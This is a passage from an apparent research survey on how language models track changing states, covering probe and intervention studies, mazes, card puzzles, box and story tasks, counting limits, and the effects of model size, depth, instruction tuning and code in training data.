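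#### How far actions depart from the decoded state

To compare the actions with the decoded state, Okcu and colleagues fitted a value *g* to each state so that the model's own choices looked as reasonable as possible. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from action *a* in state *s*, the *belief-action gap* is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

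The averages weight each state by the probability that the probes give it. Suppose the probes give 80% to a cell where moving left leads to a state worth 1 and moving right leads to a state worth 0, and 20% to a cell where the values are reversed. Moving left is worth 0.8 on average and moving right 0.2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, and from 0.316 to 0.199 on the held-out states. The model's actions therefore became more consistent with the decoded state, but that state became less precise, so a sharper estimate of position at the final tokens can't explain the improvement.

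However, the gap is only as reliable as the fitted values. On new states, the value model predicted 29.2% of the actions chosen without reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, and 45.2% of those chosen after reasoning. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the values describe the agent's choices badly, and the gap may shrink after reasoning partly because the values fit those choices better.

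A gap of 0.288 also remained after reasoning on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right both times. About 96% of these decisions must come from states that the probes had seen in training, because the exact position was right after reasoning on only about 100 of the 762 held-out decisions. Correct predictions on states seen in training are weaker evidence of what the vectors represent, so the gap does less to show that the model chose wrong or inconsistent actions despite a correct state.

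#### Correct reports and wrong moves

In the three clearest cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered yes when Okcu and colleagues asked whether that direction was blocked. During reasoning, the preferred action changed from an optimal one to a worse one in 161 cases. In 66 of these, the model answered all six questions about the current state correctly, so incorrect reports do not explain those changes.

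The model answered these questions in separate runs. A question such as "Is the cell to your left a wall?" directs the model's attention to one cell, and the model may compute the answer only because it was asked. Okcu and colleagues make this point and leave the reports out of their gap measure. The model may report a wall in one run without having computed it in the run where it chose the move.

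Their interventions targeted the choice of action, not the agent's position, so they don't settle the matter either. Adding a direction associated with another action to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction of the same size. Replacing the full vectors at these tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding one sentence asserting that the second-choice action was correct worked far more often, including in 62.5% of cases where the model already strongly preferred its first choice. The vector edits left the rest of the reasoning text intact, so the model could have recovered its original choice from there.

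### Reading every card and choosing the wrong ones

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can get individual facts right but still fail at a decision that depends on all of them. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed such models two, four, six or eight cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The model had to select the only set of three items (two if there were only two cards) that stayed within the budgets and met the other requirements.

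Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly when it saw them one at a time. It made a valid selection in 99.75% of cases with two cards and 5.75% with eight. The two-card case involves no choice, because both cards have to be selected. With eight cards, there are 56 ways to choose three, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The much larger Gemma 3 27B also read every card correctly but made a valid selection from eight in only 19.75% of cases.

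Two controls show that reading and finding the cards accounts for only part of the difficulty. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B about each card while it could see all eight. It got everything right in 362 of 400 cases, but its selection was valid in 5.8% of those 362. When given descriptions of the three target cards, four of the models found all three in 66% to 98% of cases, compared with 6% to 12.5% when they had to work out the selection.

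#### What the probes found

Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last prompt token, before the model began its answer. One set predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid selection, and another predicted whether the model's answer would be valid. They scored both by AUROC, where chance is 0.5. With eight cards shown as images, the probes scored 0.685 to 0.729 for card membership and 0.521 to 0.611 for answer validity across the four models.

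They don't report these scores separately for wrong answers. But the four models were wrong in at least 87% of cases with eight cards, so the membership score mostly reflects wrong answers.

With a score of 0.7, the three cards that the probes rate highest would all be correct only about 10% of the time, assuming that the ratings for members and non-members follow two bell curves of the same width, independently for each card. The models themselves gave a valid answer about as often, so the probes provide no sign of a complete solution that the models failed to report.

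Membership was much easier to decode with four cards than with eight. The models may compute a weaker solution for larger sets, or the probe may be relying on the attributes of individual cards. Selecting three cards out of four means finding the one to leave out, which may stand out by its price or its lack of compatible items. With eight cards, five must be left out, and a card's own attributes are less predictive of whether it belongs with the others.

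#### Replacing the model's vectors

For the intervention, Dai and colleagues changed one card outside the solution so that it looked cheap and valuable but was compatible with nothing. The correct selection stayed the same. They kept the cases where the model chose correctly before the change and wrongly after it, then copied vectors from the successful run into the failed one. As a control, they copied vectors from a successful run with a different solution.

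With four cards and every prompt position replaced, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recovered the right answer as follows, in per cent:

| Block (layer) | Vectors from the same puzzle | Vectors from another puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 24 | 88 | not reported here |
| 27 | 3 | 2 |

Dai and colleagues report a difference of 87.9 points between the two kinds of replacement, which implies that the control scored zero at block 24.

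The success at block 0 was nearly guaranteed, because replacing every prompt vector at the first layer is almost the same as showing the model the original cards. The result at block 24 is more informative, because the answer still depended on the prompt's vectors there but no longer did by block 27. With eight cards, the vectors from the same puzzle still had a 67-percentage-point advantage at block 24.

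These results do not show that the failed run contained the solution, because the repair used vectors from a run that had solved the puzzle. Such a repair suggests that the failed run never computed the state or lost it, rather than that it failed to read the state out. A test for readout failure would have to leave the failed run's own representation of the solution in place and make the model use it. Dai and colleagues also decline to conclude that a complete solution was already there.

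### Ingredients or an assembled answer

In such results, the probe may be finding only the ingredients of an answer and learning from its labels how to combine them. Another experiment by Okcu and colleagues, in a maze with four rooms, shows how this could happen. A value model fitted to the agent's own actions predicted 45.4% of them. When they used the same vectors but fitted the model to a perfect planner's actions, it predicted 96.0% of those. They take this as a sign that the vectors contain a clearer ordering of good and bad actions than the agent's behaviour does. But if the vectors only identify each location, the value model could still learn from the planner's labels which locations lie closer to the goal. An agent that makes irregular mistakes is also harder to predict than a planner that makes none.

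The reply is more convincing when the label depends on simple attributes, as with the cards, than for Lu and colleagues' identifiers, where the probe would have needed to search a list of 100 pairs.

Even a successful intervention doesn't fully settle whether a decoded state governs the answer. *A Bag of Concepts? (2026)* distinguishes what a model says about who did what to whom from the internal process that assigns those roles. A direction can change the model's answer without being part of that process. The study therefore tests separately whether a probe can decode the role, whether moving the vectors along a fitted direction changes the answer, and whether the model needs that direction. It fits its directions on sentences whose templates and entities don't occur in the test.

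A linear probe can also miss a state that is available to the model. If the model stores a role and its occupant as a product of two vectors, the probe may not detect the link between them, and it would look as if the model had never computed the state.

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct need particular care when the answer is wrong. In Subhnil and colleagues' study of mathematics, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written solution reached 0.77 to 0.78. Among the larger model's wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, the probe rated 81% as probably correct.

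### Which cases are readout failures

The best evidence for a readout failure comes from Feng and colleagues' misled models. The links between people and their attributes could be decoded while the answers contradicted them, and the model uses such links when it answers normally. Mallen and colleagues designed their models to have a similar separation between what can be decoded and what the model answers. In both cases, something other than a long chain of updates caused the error.

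The failure on Lu and colleagues' identifiers is probably narrower, in that the model finds the right entry but doesn't reproduce its content. An experimenter could confirm this by erasing the location signal on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers became wrong, the model was using the signal, and finding the signal when the model answers incorrectly would mean that a later step failed. The evidence is weaker for the 30 documents because the probes were less accurate and may have failed on the same questions as the model.

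The evidence from the agent's collisions with walls is so far only a gap between two measurements taken in separate runs. To test for a readout failure, researchers could probe for the blocked cell in the run that chose the move, then intervene on what the probe finds. The card puzzles also show only a gap, between reading facts and combining them. The model may not have computed the solution, which would explain the gap at least as well as a readout failure. Comparisons between forced-choice and generated answers have the same problem. Without a test of whether the model uses it, any decoded state may turn out to have no effect on the answer. Tang and colleagues, for example, could decode the remove tag at the box number, but erasing it did not bring the removed object back.

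## Effects of model size

Larger models usually score higher on tests of state tracking, but a single score doesn't show what has improved. A larger model might copy the opening description more reliably, make fewer mistakes per update, or handle more updates before its accuracy drops sharply. It might also just be better at reporting a state that smaller models represent too.

Suppose one model is right 95% of the time with no updates and handles each update correctly 80% of the time. Another is right only 60% of the time with no updates but handles each update correctly 95% of the time. The first is more accurate after one update (76% to 57%), but the second is more accurate after seven (42% to 20%). A test with few updates would therefore rank them differently from a test with many.

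In Rezaee and colleagues' HandSwap results, Llama 3 70B handled one swap without error and Llama 3 8B didn't, but both were mostly guessing from the third swap on. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters but could track only about one more swap.

### Tracking objects in short stories

Size has a more gradual effect when the text is a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, used templates to generate stories about someone tidying a room. The stories have five levels of complexity:

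1. One object goes into one place.
2. One object moves from one place to another.
3. Two objects move among three places.
4. Three objects move among three places, with their movements interleaved.
5. Four objects move among four places (models only).

In the open version of the task, the model or person completes a sentence such as "The key is in the". In the forced-choice version, people pick one of two endings, such as the character taking the watch from the basket or taking it from the bag. A model answers correctly if it gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

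The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded people's results on any task where they scored below 50%, which left 41 people for open answers and 43 for forced choice. From the first level to the fourth, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on open answers and from 89.0% to 76.0% on forced choice. How recently the story had mentioned the queried object made no significant difference, so the decline probably came from the complexity of the situation.

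The table gives overall accuracy in per cent. Guessing gives 50% on forced choice.

| | Forced choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (levels 1–4) | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Pythia 70M | 53.5 | |
| Pythia 12B | 89.6 | |
| OLMo 2 1B, base | 88.5 | |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction-tuned | 78.0 | 55.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | | 65.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, instruction-tuned | | 93.5 |

Pythia models improved with each increase in size, and their odds of choosing correctly rose by about a third with each doubling in size. The smallest model was barely distinguishable from guessing, which usually scores between 46% and 54% on 550 questions. The 410-million-parameter model already reached human level. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level.

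In the OLMo 2 family, complexity lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 18 percentage points and the 13-billion model's by 7. The 32-billion base model broke the pattern by scoring lower than the 13-billion one. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that changes in its training caused this, and they excluded it when they estimated the effect of size. Excluding one of four models is a substantial omission, though Pythia's eight models show the same trend without any exclusions.

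The human baseline comes from people reading under time pressure. People who could reread the story, as in the comparison Kim and Schuster favour, would probably do much better.

#### What the stories require

The higher levels add objects and movements but don't lengthen the chain of changes to the queried object. In the published examples, the story places or moves that object at most twice, and its final location is always the last place named for it. Answering therefore requires finding the latest statement about that object among statements about others. Added complexity lowers larger models' scores less, which suggests that they are better at ignoring distractors, although score differences also tend to shrink near 100%.

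Some forced choices are even easier because the wrong ending names a place that doesn't appear in the story. This happens in three of the eleven published examples. If these are typical, a model that chose endings with places from the story and otherwise guessed would score about 64%. The two endings also differ in where the character puts the object next, which the story doesn't determine, so a model's general bias toward some words can affect the score.

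Associations between objects and places don't explain the results. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" and with unlikely words such as "volcano" and "happiness". Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original for every model family.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests and answer questions. It raised OLMo 2's accuracy on open answers by up to 52.4 points but didn't improve its accuracy on forced-choice questions. The 1-billion-parameter model's forced-choice accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to express what it has tracked, not its ability to track.

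The base models' results support this view, because these models preferred the correct ending far more often than chance but were at or below chance on open answers. The open-answer prompt required a single word and included several format rules, and base models have little training in following such instructions. Many of their wrong answers may therefore come from not following the instructions. The study did not use probes or interventions that could show whether any of these errors are readout failures.

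After tuning, the gap between forced-choice and open-answer scores is smaller than it looks, because guessing raises forced-choice scores. The tuned 1-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% on forced choice and 55.3% on open answers. A model that knew 56% of the answers and guessed between two options on the rest would also score 78% on forced choice, so the gap is little evidence that the tuned model knows answers it fails to give on open questions. This correction for guessing is rough, however. For the human participants, it gives an estimate of 59%, well below the 75.3% they got right on open answers.

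### Why small models do so much worse with boxes

A 410-million-parameter model matched people on the stories, while Llama 7B was right only 4.34% of the time about boxes affected by at least one update. These results are compatible because the tests differ in at least four ways.

One difference is that the questions in the stories ask where an object is, while those in the boxes task ask what a box contains. To list a box's contents, a model has to check every object that the text has connected with the box and leave out those that have been moved elsewhere.

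The chance score also differs, at 50% on forced choice and almost zero when the model has to list a box's contents. The number of updates matters too, because a box's contents may change seven times, while an object in the stories moves at most once after its first placement.

The scoring rule may have the largest effect on how much model size appears to matter. Suppose a box holds three objects and a model gets each one right independently. If accuracy per object rises with model size from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect lists rises from 13% to 51% to 86%. Scoring only perfect lists can therefore make a steady improvement on single objects look like an ability that only larger models have.

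Tang and colleagues report several scores for the same kind of text, which has one put instruction and boxes with up to four objects. The figures are in per cent:

| | Gemma 2 2B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| First object correct | 62 | 91 |
| Precision | 63 | 91 |
| Recall | 45 | 66 |
| Whole list correct | 1 | 19 |

CodeLlama scores about 1.5 times as high as Gemma on the first object and 19 times as high on the whole list. Some of Gemma's errors have little to do with tracking. In 15% of all cases it answered "key", apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase, and in another 15% it listed every object in the text. The two models come from different families and were trained differently, so size alone may not explain the gap.

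Artificial wording alone doesn't seem to make small models fail. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters instructions such as "Move the hat from Box A to Box B", then asked where one object was. Accuracy generally rose with model size and fell as the number of boxes and moves grew. In the largest model, the attention heads that mattered most focused on the destination in the last instruction about the queried object. As with the stories, the model could answer by looking up the latest location.

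The same study shows that more updates can make a test easier. In another task, the text names the new state after every action ("take action M, go to state b, take action K, go to state a"), and the model predicts the result of one more action. Accuracy generally improved with longer sequences, because they were more likely to already contain the same state and action. The study's attention analysis suggested that models were matching earlier patterns instead of tracking the state. Larger models didn't always do better, since a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories did worse than a Pythia model less than half its size.

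An experimenter could test which difference explains the conflict by asking forced-choice questions about the box scenarios and asking for complete lists after the stories. Drożdż and Heilbron changed all these features at once, so their results show that small models can track objects in stories but don't explain why the same models struggle with boxes.

### Counting letters until the count fails

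The largest models handle the stories almost perfectly, so tests of their limits need longer sequences. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants to count repeated letters, as in "a, a, a, a", without tools. Each letter is an update that adds 1 to the count.

The test starts at a length of *L* = 32. It uses 16 sequences with lengths *x<sub>k</sub>* chosen at random between 0.8*L* and 1.2*L*, and calculates the average error of the model's counts *x̂<sub>k</sub>* as a share of *L*:

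$$\text{error}(L) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{|\hat{x}_k - x_k|}{L}$$

If the error is below 5%, the test moves on to longer sequences. Otherwise it searches between the longest length passed and the shortest length failed. The result is the model's *stable counting capacity*. A model that always answered *L* would have an average error of 10% and fail. A model that is slightly wrong every time can still pass, so a model may miscount sequences shorter than its capacity.

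Every model had a measurable limit on how far it could count, generally far below the length of text it could accept. The failures were sudden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted correctly up to its limit and then often gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when these were far from the true count. If it had made small independent mistakes at each letter, its counts would have drifted gradually. In a harder test, which involved counting records that met a rule, the best model reached 416 matches. The frontier results on StateBench are also consistent with sudden failure at great length.

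Lack of depth is an unlikely cause of these mistakes. The order of the letters doesn't matter, so the model doesn't have to process them one at a time. An associative scan would need only five rounds for 27 letters, the length at which Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake, and the model has 62 layers.

Dai and Fan found a direction in this Gemma model's residual stream that tracked the count almost perfectly, but stopped tracking it at the point where the model started answering incorrectly. Replacing vectors with those from sequences of other lengths changed the answer when done at the letters in the middle layers, or at the final token only in late layers. The model therefore seems to build up the count at the letters and then transfer it to the final token.

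The loss of a readable count is evidence against a readout failure, but it isn't conclusive. Dai and Fan fitted the direction only to successful runs, and the model might represent larger numbers differently. In 40 tests on failed counts, they moved the final token's vector along this direction to where the correct count should be. This didn't reliably repair the answers, so producing the number must depend on more than this direction.

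Dai and Fan conclude that increasing model size won't be enough to fix the problem, but their data support a weaker conclusion about size. Although newer models often had higher capacities, they differ from older ones in training as well as size, and the paper mainly compares capacities with other benchmarks rather than with parameter counts. Changing the letter or the separator also shifted several models' capacities, which a change in size can't explain.

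### Parameters and depth

Larger models usually have more layers as well as more parameters, so an effect of size could be an effect of depth. Extra parameters within a layer can let it store more information or distinguish more cases, but they don't make room for another dependent step the way extra layers do.

In the Pythia family, the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter model (16 versus 24), but it was more accurate on the stories. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to limit small models on this task, which makes sense if they only need to find the latest location of one object.

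Depth should matter more when each update depends on the result of the previous one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, strengthened Liu and colleagues' result on logarithmic depth. They proved that a transformer can gain the extra depth by repeating the same block of layers, without adding parameters. If the depth were fixed, the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits.

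Their construction handles sequences of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 440,000 symbols with 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 70B. It therefore needs four more layers each time the length doubles, while an ideal scan needs one. The extra layers route information between positions and clear old values from the residual stream.

A model with suitable weights could handle sequences of these lengths, but training doesn't necessarily produce such weights. Llama 3 70B also has 80 layers, yet it failed early on HandSwap. As Mozer and colleagues point out, models of limited depth can learn clever solutions for sequences of a particular length, so success at that length doesn't prove that a model has learned a general method.

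Few experiments vary depth and width separately. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths at a fixed width of 512, and of different widths at a fixed depth of six layers. The depth needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the input length, closely matching their theory.

*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* varied the number of layers, but each added layer also added parameters. Even so, the success of its two-layer model with modified attention suggests that the number of links a model can follow mattered more than the number of parameters.

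*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compared five models with 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer with a width of 125 to ten layers with a width of 40. All five had similar accuracy on graph problems, and the wide, shallow models ran faster. The graphs had only 50 or 100 nodes, and the problems may not have required long chains of dependent steps. The result is a reason not to assume that depth always helps, but it doesn't conflict with the theory for permutations.

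### Measuring the state and its use across sizes

No published study appears to vary both model size and the number of updates while measuring how well probes find a state and whether the model uses it. Tang and colleagues used probes and interventions on models with 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the models come from different families, and most of the interventions involve a single operation. Li, Raman and colleagues tested ten models from three families at different numbers of moves, but they used no probes and, for the boxes task, patched only GPT-2 XL, with two moves. Dai and Fan used both probes and interventions across many counts, but mostly in one model.

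Higher probe accuracy in larger models wouldn't necessarily mean that their answers depend more on the direction the probe finds. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in one token, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are too close in size to show an effect of scale. Patching the final token's vector along the average difference between the pairs worked about as well as replacing the whole vector. Patching along the direction that decoded the state most accurately had a much smaller effect.

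An experiment could test the Pythia models, which share a design and training data, on texts with an increasing number of updates to the queried object. Suppose a small and a large model represent the correct state equally often after five updates, and erasing that state makes correct answers wrong in both, but the small model answers wrongly more often. Greater size would then mainly improve how the model uses the state to answer. If the small model's errors instead occurred where the state was missing, the larger model would be better at computing or retaining it. Including both the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models would also help show whether the number of layers or parameters matters more.

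## Effects of code and other training data

Models of the same size can differ widely in how well they track states if they were trained on different data. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. After one update to a box, Code Llama 13B lists the box's contents correctly 61% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama 2 13B.

Training on code may help because predicting the next token in a program can require tracking exact values. Suppose a program sets `x = 4`, then `y = x + 3`, then `x = y`, and ends with a test that `x == 7`. A model can predict the 7 correctly only by following the values of both variables. The next word in a recipe rarely depends so exactly on where the eggs are. Kim and Schuster suggested in 2023 that code therefore gives a stronger training signal than ordinary text, after seeing GPT-3.5 succeed at tracking the contents of boxes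 where GPT-3 failed. However, OpenAI had published little about either model's training data, so Kim and Schuster couldn't check whether code explained the difference.

### Base models and their code-trained versions

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested the idea on open models. They compared base models with versions of them trained further on code, and gave each model the basic boxes task with two worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of updates to the queried box. The baseline guesses from the nouns mentioned with that box.

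| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 91 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
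| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 | 41 | 37 | 43 | 38 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Gemma | 96 | 46 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| CodeGemma | 91 | 54 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek are clearly better than their base models. Llama 2 7B gains mainly on questions with zero or one update, and even its code version doesn't beat the baseline once an update has affected the box. Gemma gains mainly after one or two updates. The last column is based on only 29 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than 3 points.

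The effect of code training on this decline depends on model size. At 13 billion parameters, the code model starts with higher accuracy than the base model, but both lose about two thirds of their accuracy between one update and four. At 70 billion parameters, the two models start only 5 points apart, but the base model loses 70% of its accuracy over the same range, while the code model loses 47%. The result for the larger models is closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

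Part of the benefit of code training comes from copying unchanged states more accurately. DeepSeek misreported more than a quarter of the boxes that no instruction had changed, while its code version misreported only 3%. But better copying can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy after one update also rose, from 8% to 58%.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. Code Llama 13B scored 61% after one update, but Tang and colleagues measured 20% when they also gave two examples and asked about all the boxes. Kim and colleagues' wording makes copying easier. Just forcing answers into the right format raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 55% to 62%.

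### Chat tuning and mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tested models with *alignment tuning*, their term for training that makes a model more useful in conversation, for example by having it imitate good answers or favour answers people prefer. The table gives the percentage correct on all questions with at least one update, for each base model and for versions with code training, alignment tuning or both.

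| Base model | Base | Code | Alignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 11 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18 | 40 | 24 | 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49 | 59 | 53 | 65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6 | 38 | 19 | 34 |
| Gemma | 24 | 30 | 32 | 39 |

Alignment tuning improved every base model, and the smallest Llama 2 model improved more than the larger ones. It had mixed effects on code models and made DeepSeek-Coder worse. The best score, 64.9%, came from Code Llama 70B with alignment tuning.

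Alignment tuning improved Llama 2 7B's accuracy more than training on 500 billion tokens of code did. Conversation data probably includes little practice at tracking objects moved between boxes, so the tuning is more likely to have helped the model follow the examples and give a complete answer. On stories, instruction tuning similarly improved open answers but not forced choices. Some of the base model's errors may therefore be failures to express a state it could have computed, but accuracy scores can't confirm this. The tuned models also had a small advantage because Kim and colleagues tried two prompt formats on each of them and kept the better one.

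Training on mathematics, another kind of highly structured text, brought small gains at best. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B with further training on mathematics, scored 47.86% on questions with at least one update, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored 41%, 3 points more than DeepSeek-Coder. Mistral 7B fell from 28% to 20% after training on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

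These comparisons don't show that mathematics is less useful than code. Mistral's mathematics data set was tiny compared with Code Llama's data set, and its solutions were model-generated. Llemma and DeepSeek-Math were trained on much larger collections, but both had already been trained on code and may have learned from it whatever mathematics could add. The models without code training also received mathematics as instructions and answers, while those already trained on code received it as ordinary documents.

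### What arithmetic training changed inside Llama 7B

Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on arithmetic and called the result FLoat. Accuracy on their boxes test, in which nothing moves, rose from 66% to 82%. Goat, another version of Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, also scored 82%, while Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%.

Kim and colleagues also tested FLoat and found almost no benefit. Its accuracy on boxes with at least one update was 5.85%, compared with 4.34% for Llama 7B, and on untouched boxes it fell from 98% to 89%. The wording of the two tests probably explains the conflicting results. Prakash and colleagues put the object first, so the model has to look up the object instead of copying the words after the box's name. Arithmetic training seems to have improved this lookup without teaching the model to apply updates.

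The 72 attention heads that perform the lookup in Llama 7B still do most of it after fine-tuning. On their own, they were right 72% of the time in FLoat and 73% in Goat, more often than the full original model. Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in these two arithmetic models separately and found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the existing circuit and added heads to it.

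They then ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied activations from the fine-tuned circuit into the original. This raised the original model's accuracy, mainly by improving its information about the position of the right object, which later heads use to find the word. The original model's errors therefore came at least partly from weak lookup. They can't have come from failing to compute a state, because the description states the answer outright.

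The same exchange of activations between Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B, on texts with updates, would help explain the much larger effect of training on code. If activations from Code Llama's lookup heads corrected Llama 2's answers, training on code would mainly have improved retrieval. If correcting the answers also required vectors from the update instructions, it would have changed how the model represents updates.

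### More code or more training

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the code models in these pairs have seen more text in total than their base models. Another 500 billion tokens of ordinary English might also have helped Llama 2. The pairs also provide little evidence about how much code is needed. DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion tokens of code and gained far more than Code Llama 7B did with 500 billion, which suggests that the amount matters, but the two families differ in other ways.

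Some kinds of tracking don't require training on large amounts of code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* found that a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, trained on only 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language, tracked entities in stories with human-level accuracy. Code may therefore help mainly with the program-like instructions of the boxes task. But Pythia's training data contained some code, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to track entities without any.

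Separating these explanations requires training models from scratch on different mixtures. Petty and colleagues did this with 374-million-parameter transformers, in two ways:

- In the *competitive* setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from 0% to 90%. More code meant less English.
- In the *additive* setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens of English, with code on top until it made up half of the total. For comparison, other models saw the same total amount of text but only English.

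Each mixture was used to train five models with different random seeds. Code helped with tasks that have a formal output. When the models had to translate sentences with unfamiliar structures into simple logical formulas, the fitted trend rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 in the additive one. In the competitive setting, the models did best at arithmetic with many digits when the mixture was 40% to 50% code. With more code, the models got worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones and at answering general-knowledge questions.

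None of the tasks that Petty and colleagues discuss in detail involves tracking entities, and their results don't settle whether code would help on the boxes task. That task is in English, but its rigid instructions resemble a program. If this resemblance is what matters, a higher share of code in the training data should raise accuracy on boxes more than on stories. Kim and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who improved results on bAbI, a set of simple questions about short texts, by adding code to the pretraining data.

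Other mixture experiments are harder to use for this question. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) starts from a mixture with 19.9% code and raises that share. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code, with no code-free baseline. The share of curated sources such as books and Wikipedia also rises across these mixtures, from 10% to 30%, so a difference between the models could come from either change.

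#### Training on the exercises themselves

A more direct approach is to put tracking exercises into the training data. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested whether this helps a model write programs. Every model's training data was 70% ordinary Python code. The rest was a varying mixture of programming instructions with solutions, 12 kinds of generated exercise (including running code and changing a stored state), and 15 standard test tasks such as tracing the value of a variable.

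For each generated exercise and standard test task, Rubin compared nine runs to see whether more training examples of it went with a larger improvement on it. They did for 10 of the 12 exercises but only 4 of the 15 test tasks. After a correction for the number of comparisons, those counts fell to 6 and 2. More examples of a task therefore didn't reliably make a model better at it, though nine runs can easily miss a small effect.

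Rubin measured the share of 164 programming problems that models solved at least once in 20 attempts after identical fine-tuning. The share was 15.9% when the variable part of the training data was all generated exercises, 19.5% when it was all programming instructions, 22.6% when it was a quarter exercises and three quarters instructions, and 16.5% when it was all ordinary Python. The model trained on the mix solved about five more problems than the one trained on instructions alone. Because the exercises also cover search, planning and logic, this gain can't be credited to state tracking in particular.

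### Code that prints some of its variables

Most of these experiments treat code as one kind of text, but code differs in how often it reveals the values of its variables. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* varies this directly. A short version of its Python sessions looks like this:

```
>>> a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> print(a)
2
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
3
```

Only the printed values depend on the state. A session of 64 commands with a print after every eighth has eight prints, while the usual version of the permutation task would give a correct answer after each of its 64 steps. Each print also shows only part of the state. If it showed every variable, the model could ignore everything before the latest print.

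The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as the prints went from one after every command to one after every fourth command. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

They then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch on the harder version: a transformer and two forms of the recurrent DeltaNet, one with β limited to 1 and one with β up to 2. Training began with sessions of 8 commands and a print after each, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print after every eighth. Only the DeltaNet with the larger range learned the task reliably. With all five random seeds, it also handled longer sessions with sparser prints than any in its training: 128 commands with a print after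 every sixteenth.

An intervention showed that this model's answers depend on a running state. The researchers gradually lowered β back to 1 or below in one head of the twelfth layer at a time, and accuracy fell only when they changed the head that had learned to keep β at 2.

The transformers may have failed where Code Llama succeeded because these commands swap values by reference, while the basic boxes task only overwrites each object's location. Training on code could therefore help a transformer look up the latest value without teaching it to follow long chains of swaps.

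#### Updates that the model can only partly see

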